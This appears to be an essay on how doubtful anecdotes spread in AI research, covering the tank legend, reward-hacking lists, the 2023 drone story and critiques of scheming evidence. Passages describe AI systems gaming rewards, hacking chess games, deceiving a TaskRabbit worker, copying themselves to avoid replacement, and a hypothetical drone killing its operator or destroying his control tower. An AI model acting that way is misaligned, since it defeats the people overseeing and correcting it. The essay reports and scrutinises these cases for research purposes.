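- It doesn't help people who build diagnostic tools, because they need real classifiers to test them on.
- It suggests that neural networks are toys whose failures are amusing and easy to spot. Branwen worries more about adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to make an otherwise reliable network fail.

Only the complaint about diagnostic tools depends on the story being untrue. The boat story is true but doesn't show how common reward hacking is, and a true story about a funny, obvious failure could make people just as complacent. But nobody can run a diagnostic tool on a network that never existed. Tool builders can make a faulty model on purpose instead of waiting for an accident, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with their husky classifier.

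Knowing the tank story may not prevent the mistake it describes. Dietterich knew it and still made the mistake with his insect photographs. The story may have helped him recognise the problem afterwards, but it hadn't prompted him to randomise the photographs. This is only one case, and people who remembered the story and avoided the mistake would have had nothing to report.

Branwen also quotes a 2017 *New York Times* article in which the story came up in a dispute over a program that two researchers had trained to infer people's sexual orientation from photographs. Tomaso Poggio of MIT used the tank story to explain how such a program might be responding to something other than faces. The article then mentioned another researcher's finding that gay people tend to post higher-quality photographs on dating sites. Only this finding gave a reason to think the suspicion might be correct, since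 the tank story just illustrated it.

Telling the tank story as fact is also risky because the teller can't answer a listener who asks where it happened, and the conversation then turns from the data to the story. A listener who later learns that the story is a legend may conclude that dataset bias is a legend too, which would be an understandable mistake if the teller gave no other evidence.

### How the legend became an incident

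The AI Incident Database has an entry for the tank story, *Image Classification of Battle Tanks*. Its description calls the story "potentially apocryphal", but the other fields treat it much like a real event. The entry for the boat, *Reinforcement Learning Reward Functions in Video Games*, has the same form:

| Field | Tank story | Boat |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged developer and deployer | US government | OpenAI |
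| Alleged harmed party | US government | OpenAI |
| Date | 20 September 2011 | 22 December 2016 |
| Is the date an estimate? | No | Yes |
| Stage | Before deployment | After deployment |
| Type of risk | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | The same |

The database's date for the tank incident is about twenty years too late, since the story was already in print in 1992. The date is probably that of a comment Branwen quotes, in which Thom Blake wrote on 20 September 2011 that the story was "probably apocryphal" and that he had failed to trace it.

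A program assigned the type of risk, and it chose the wrong one for the tank story. The network in the story had the right task but misleading photographs, so it had no goal that conflicted with anyone's. Anyone who counted incidents by type would include an event that probably never happened, and would count it under the wrong type. The database also lists the story on its page for the *United States Government*, both as an incident the government caused and as one that harmed it.

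The entry links to three reports. One, *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, argues that the event never happened. Another is a web forum comment about a team that simulated a long space mission to find the best way to share food, water and electricity among three crew members. According to Branwen's summary, the program was supposed to maximise the total number of days the crew lived, and its best plan was to kill two of them and keep the third alive as long as possible.

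That summary is not quite consistent. Suppose the ship carries enough supplies to keep one person alive for 300 days. Three people could live for 100 days each, or one could live for 300, so the total survival time is the same. Killing two people would help if the program were maximising the time until the last person died, so someone retelling the story may have changed the measure or left out some other limit on the supplies.

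In 2022 the database's editors adopted a stricter definition of an incident and downgraded several entries to "issues". Their list of changes says they removed a set of computer-written Christmas carols because the project "was designed to be humorous and is in fact humorous". They named the tank story only as a candidate for later removal, because it may be apocryphal, and it was still listed as an incident in 2026. The editors had downgraded real events that harmed nobody but kept a story that is probably a legend. A field marking events as unconfirmed would let readers exclude them from counts.

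### Doubtful entries in lists of examples

Krakovna's list of specification gaming examples gives more information about its sources. For most entries, it names both the original source and the person who passed the example on. Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed the System* (2018) called it a "master list of scholarly references", and most of the entries do cite papers or laboratory reports. But a later copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, includes several with weaker support:

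- Someone connected a neural network to a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, and rewarded it for moving fast without hitting its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on the back. The source is a post on Twitter, which the list credits to a Tumblr blog.
- A program that evolved to classify images worked out the labels from where the files were stored on a hard drive. The source is a reader's comment under an article about how Microsoft ranked its employees.
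- An agent playing the game *Montezuma's Revenge* made a key reappear by exploiting a flaw in the emulator, the software that runs the game. The entry itself warns that this may be an intended feature of the game.

The Roomba story is plausible. If the robot hits a wall ten times while reversing, its sensors register no collisions, so it gets the full reward for speed. Anyone with a similar robot could try this. But the claim that it happened rests on one short post, and the list includes no video or details of the training. The same list includes a better-documented case of a robot going backwards. In a 2004 paper, Vamplew described a robot that was rewarded for staying on a track. It reversed along a straight section by alternately turning left and right, instead of following the track around a curve.

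Some of the citations are wrong in a less obvious way. The list cites Sims's 1994 paper as the original source for his twitching swimmers and for the creatures that knocked their body parts together, but neither appears in that paper. Both stories are in the 2018 collection by Lehman and colleagues, which the list also cites.

Writers can make mistakes even when they use a good source. Hackaday described the list's experiment in which food and poison alternated, and wrote that the resulting model was unreliable "in the real world". But the experiment used simulated animals, and nobody had used the model to pick real mushrooms.

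In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018) told three stories from other researchers, but wrote that they were "all secondhand accounts" and that he had seen no videos of them. In one, an agent was learning to cross a room where penalties were everywhere and rewards were hard to reach, so it walked out of bounds to end the attempt. In another, a robot arm that was supposed to reach a point above a table slammed the table until the table fell over, which moved the point to the end of the arm. In the third, a robot hand was supposed to hammer in a nail but threw the hammer at it.

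A reader can check the reasoning in the first story without knowing whether it happened. Suppose the agent loses 1 point per step, gains 20 for reaching the goal, and needs 50 steps to get there. It then scores −30 if it succeeds and −2 if it leaves after two steps. Two of the stories also resemble entries in Krakovna's list that have a named source. In one, an arm moved a block to its target by moving the whole table. In the other, an agent killed itself at the end of one level of *Road Runner* to avoid losing in the next.

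Irpan was less accurate about the boat, although he could have checked that story. He wrote that the agent collected "powerups" that help a player finish faster. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* used the same word four years later and may have taken it from him.

### What corrections achieve

If a teacher tells a class that the tank story is probably untrue, some students may still use it. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, in which information keeps affecting people's reasoning after they learn it is wrong.

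In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), Johnson and Seifert gave people a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said that a closet had contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many people still used the paint and gas to explain features of the fire, such as the heavy smoke. They did this less when the messages offered another cause, such as arson. The correction alone left them without an explanation, so they went back to the one they knew.

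Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction*. On average, false information still had a very small effect after it was corrected (a correlation of −0.05, or about 0.25% of the variation in people's answers). Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the false information. They worked less well when people had heard the false information repeatedly or from a credible source, or when time had passed before the correction.

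The tank story has nearly all of these disadvantages. People have come across it many times in lectures and textbooks, and Kaufman and Branwen, neither of whom was its source, corrected it more than twenty years after it reached print.

In the fire experiments, however, the false information led to false conclusions. The main lesson of the tank story is correct, so a correction has to remove the event but keep the lesson. Johnson and Seifert's result suggests giving students a real case in place of the story.

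### The murder of Kitty Genovese

Psychology has already had to correct one of its standard stories. In March 1964 a man murdered Kitty Genovese near her home in New York. Two weeks later, the *New York Times* reported that 38 of her neighbours had watched for more than half an hour and that none had called the police during the attack. Textbooks used the story to introduce the bystander effect, in which a person is less likely to help when others are present.

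*The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping* (Manning, Levine and Collins, 2007) reports that the archives contain no evidence that there were 38 witnesses, that the witnesses saw the murder itself or that they did nothing. *The Kitty Genovese Story in Introductory Psychology Textbooks* (Griggs, 2015) reports that the discredited version still appeared in introductory textbooks.

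The bystander effect remained credible because it had separate evidence. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Darley and Latané had students talk over an intercom from separate rooms and played a recording of a supposed participant having a seizure. Eighty-five percent of the students who thought nobody else was listening went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others were listening.

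These figures don't support the picture of a victim whom everyone ignores. If five people each have a 31 percent chance of helping and decide independently, the chance that at least one of them helps is

1 − (1 − 0.31)⁵ ≈ 0.84

This is almost the same as the 85 percent for a single listener. Real bystanders can see one another and may not decide independently, so the figure is only a rough guide. But it shows how the story could mislead students about a real effect, because the experiments measured how likely each person was to help, while the story was about whether anyone helped.

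The Genovese case also partly supports Fraser's view, because the inaccurate story led Darley and Latané to run good experiments. Similarly, Henderson and Rothe used the tank legend to explain why they built Picasso. A doubtful story can prompt useful research, as long as the research doesn't rely on it. Historians could correct the Genovese story using police and court records of the murder, but the tank story has no such records, so a correction can only say that the event probably never happened.

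### The drone that attacked its operator

A more recent story about reward hacking was discredited within days. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's head of AI testing, described a simulated drone at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London, according to the society's report. The drone earned points for destroying missile sites but needed a human operator's approval for each strike. In his account, the drone killed the operator when the operator refused approval. After its trainers penalised this, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to control it.

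News outlets around the world reported the story as a real test. On 2 June the society added a correction in which Hamilton said he had misspoken and that the simulation was a thought experiment. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton also said that nobody would need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible, which is close to what Fraser had said about the tanks.

The story works well as an invented example because its lesson doesn't depend on a real drone. Suppose there are ten missile sites worth 1 point each and the operator approves only six strikes. The drone scores 6 points if it obeys and 10 if it kills the operator. A 5-point penalty for killing the operator lowers that 10 to 5, less than the score for obeying. But the drone can still score 10 by destroying the tower, so closing one loophole may not be enough.

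Calling the drone scenario a test implied, without evidence, that an existing system had found this strategy by itself and that somebody had built a simulation in which the drone could attack its own operator. Because the speaker corrected the story himself, and quickly, his correction should have been more effective than the corrections to the tank story. Nobody seems to have measured how many people still believe the test took place.

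### Anecdotes in research on scheming

Research on language models can also depend too heavily on striking stories. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI (2025) make this criticism of work on "scheming" (covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people don't want a system to have). They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes.

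The best-known signing ape, a chimpanzee called Washoe, signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. She seemed to have invented a name, but her trainers had not worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. If an ape made 100 two-sign combinations a day and one in a thousand happened to suit what was in front of it, the trainers would have an impressive story about every ten days, even if the ape understood nothing about combining signs. The psychologist Herb Terrace, who was working with another chimpanzee, Nim, recorded every exchange, counted the signs and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim.

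Summerfield and colleagues see a similar problem in a popular story about GPT-4. OpenAI reported that its model tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and deceived the worker by posing as a blind person. Retellings often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and had used the website on the model's behalf, because the model couldn't browse. The prompts and transcript are not public, so outsiders can't check what else the researcher suggested.

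Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a similar story in a lecture in July 2025. He said researchers had told a chatbot that they would replace it with another version on a different server, then found that it had copied itself there. Hinton took this as evidence that it didn't want to be shut down. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) compared his account with transcripts from Apollo Research, the organisation that ran the test, and found that a human had told the chatbot to care about its goal. A model that copies itself to carry out an assigned goal could still be dangerous, but Hinton's version doesn't distinguish it from a model that wants to survive.

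Summerfield and colleagues also question the claim in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* that both o3 and DeepSeek R1 "often" hacked their chess matches. They accept it for o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74 percent of games, but the figure for R1 was 8 percent. They add that the paper's definition of a hack included unexpected moves, which could simply be bad moves.

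One reply is that a single case is enough to show that a danger exists. Researchers made this point about a test in which a model traded shares on inside information and then lied about it. They called the result an "existence proof" and declined to estimate how likely the behavior was in practice. Summerfield and colleagues respond with the example of a tennis player who calls a good serve out. Observers need to see whether it happens again to tell whether the player is cheating or made a mistake.

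Both sides have a point, because they are answering different questions. One well-documented deception refutes a developer's claim that a model never deceives users, however rarely it happens, so researchers who look for failures can learn a lot from one case. But a single case can't show that a model tends to deceive, which is the claim that Summerfield and colleagues mainly criticise. Even showing that a model deceived someone once requires a full record. Without the transcript, readers can't tell from the TaskRabbit story how much of the deception was the model's own.

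Summerfield and colleagues also consider the argument that people should accept weaker evidence because the possible harm is so great. They reply that researchers should apply the same standard of evidence however much is at stake, because work that isn't credible damages the whole field. They are right about what researchers should believe, but this doesn't rule out taking precautions on weak evidence, as people do when they leave a building because an alarm might be real.

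*Scheming in the wild* (2026) accepts parts of the criticism, namely that some experiments produced anecdotes instead of testing hypotheses, and that showing a model can scheme doesn't show that it tends to. It still considers the behavior concerning, and looks for incidents outside the laboratory. Such incidents aren't open to the objection that researchers staged them, but they can't by themselves show how often models scheme.

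### A disclaimer, an invention or a real case

The easiest remedy is to add a disclaimer to the tank story, but disclaimers often get lost, as Fraser's did. At least eight of the versions Branwen quotes include a warning, from "legend" in 1992 to "urban myth" in 2012, yet other writers kept telling the story as fact throughout those years. Research notes have the same problem. Summerfield and colleagues describe a post that Apollo Research opened by warning that its analysis was less rigorous than a published paper's, and point out that such warnings don't stop others from citing the results as firmer than they are.

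An openly invented example avoids this problem, since nobody can discover that it is untrue. The cleaning robot in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* is a good one because readers can use its numbers to see exactly when a proxy is hackable. Invented examples also suit failures too dangerous to stage, such as a drone attacking its operator, though Hamilton's talk shows that the speaker has to say at the start that the example is invented. But they can't persuade anyone who doubts that such things happen. Irpan says he is sick of stories about an imaginary superhuman AI that makes paperclips, because real examples "happen all the time".

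A documented case is usually the best choice for teaching dataset bias. Dietterich's insect case has almost the same plot as the tank story and takes no longer to tell. Teachers who want an example with tanks can use MSTAR, where students can hide the vehicles in the images and see how much a classifier learns from the ground around them. If students already know the legend, a teacher could say that it probably never happened and immediately describe one of these cases. This would give students a replacement for the story, which helped in Johnson and Seifert's experiment.

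Documented cases also change when people copy them from one another. Irpan's post mentions power-ups in the boat example, where OpenAI's original account has targets. A few months after publishing the post, Irpan added a note asking anyone who wanted to use one of its examples to cite the paper it came from. Readers who went back to the source for the boat would have found the difference.
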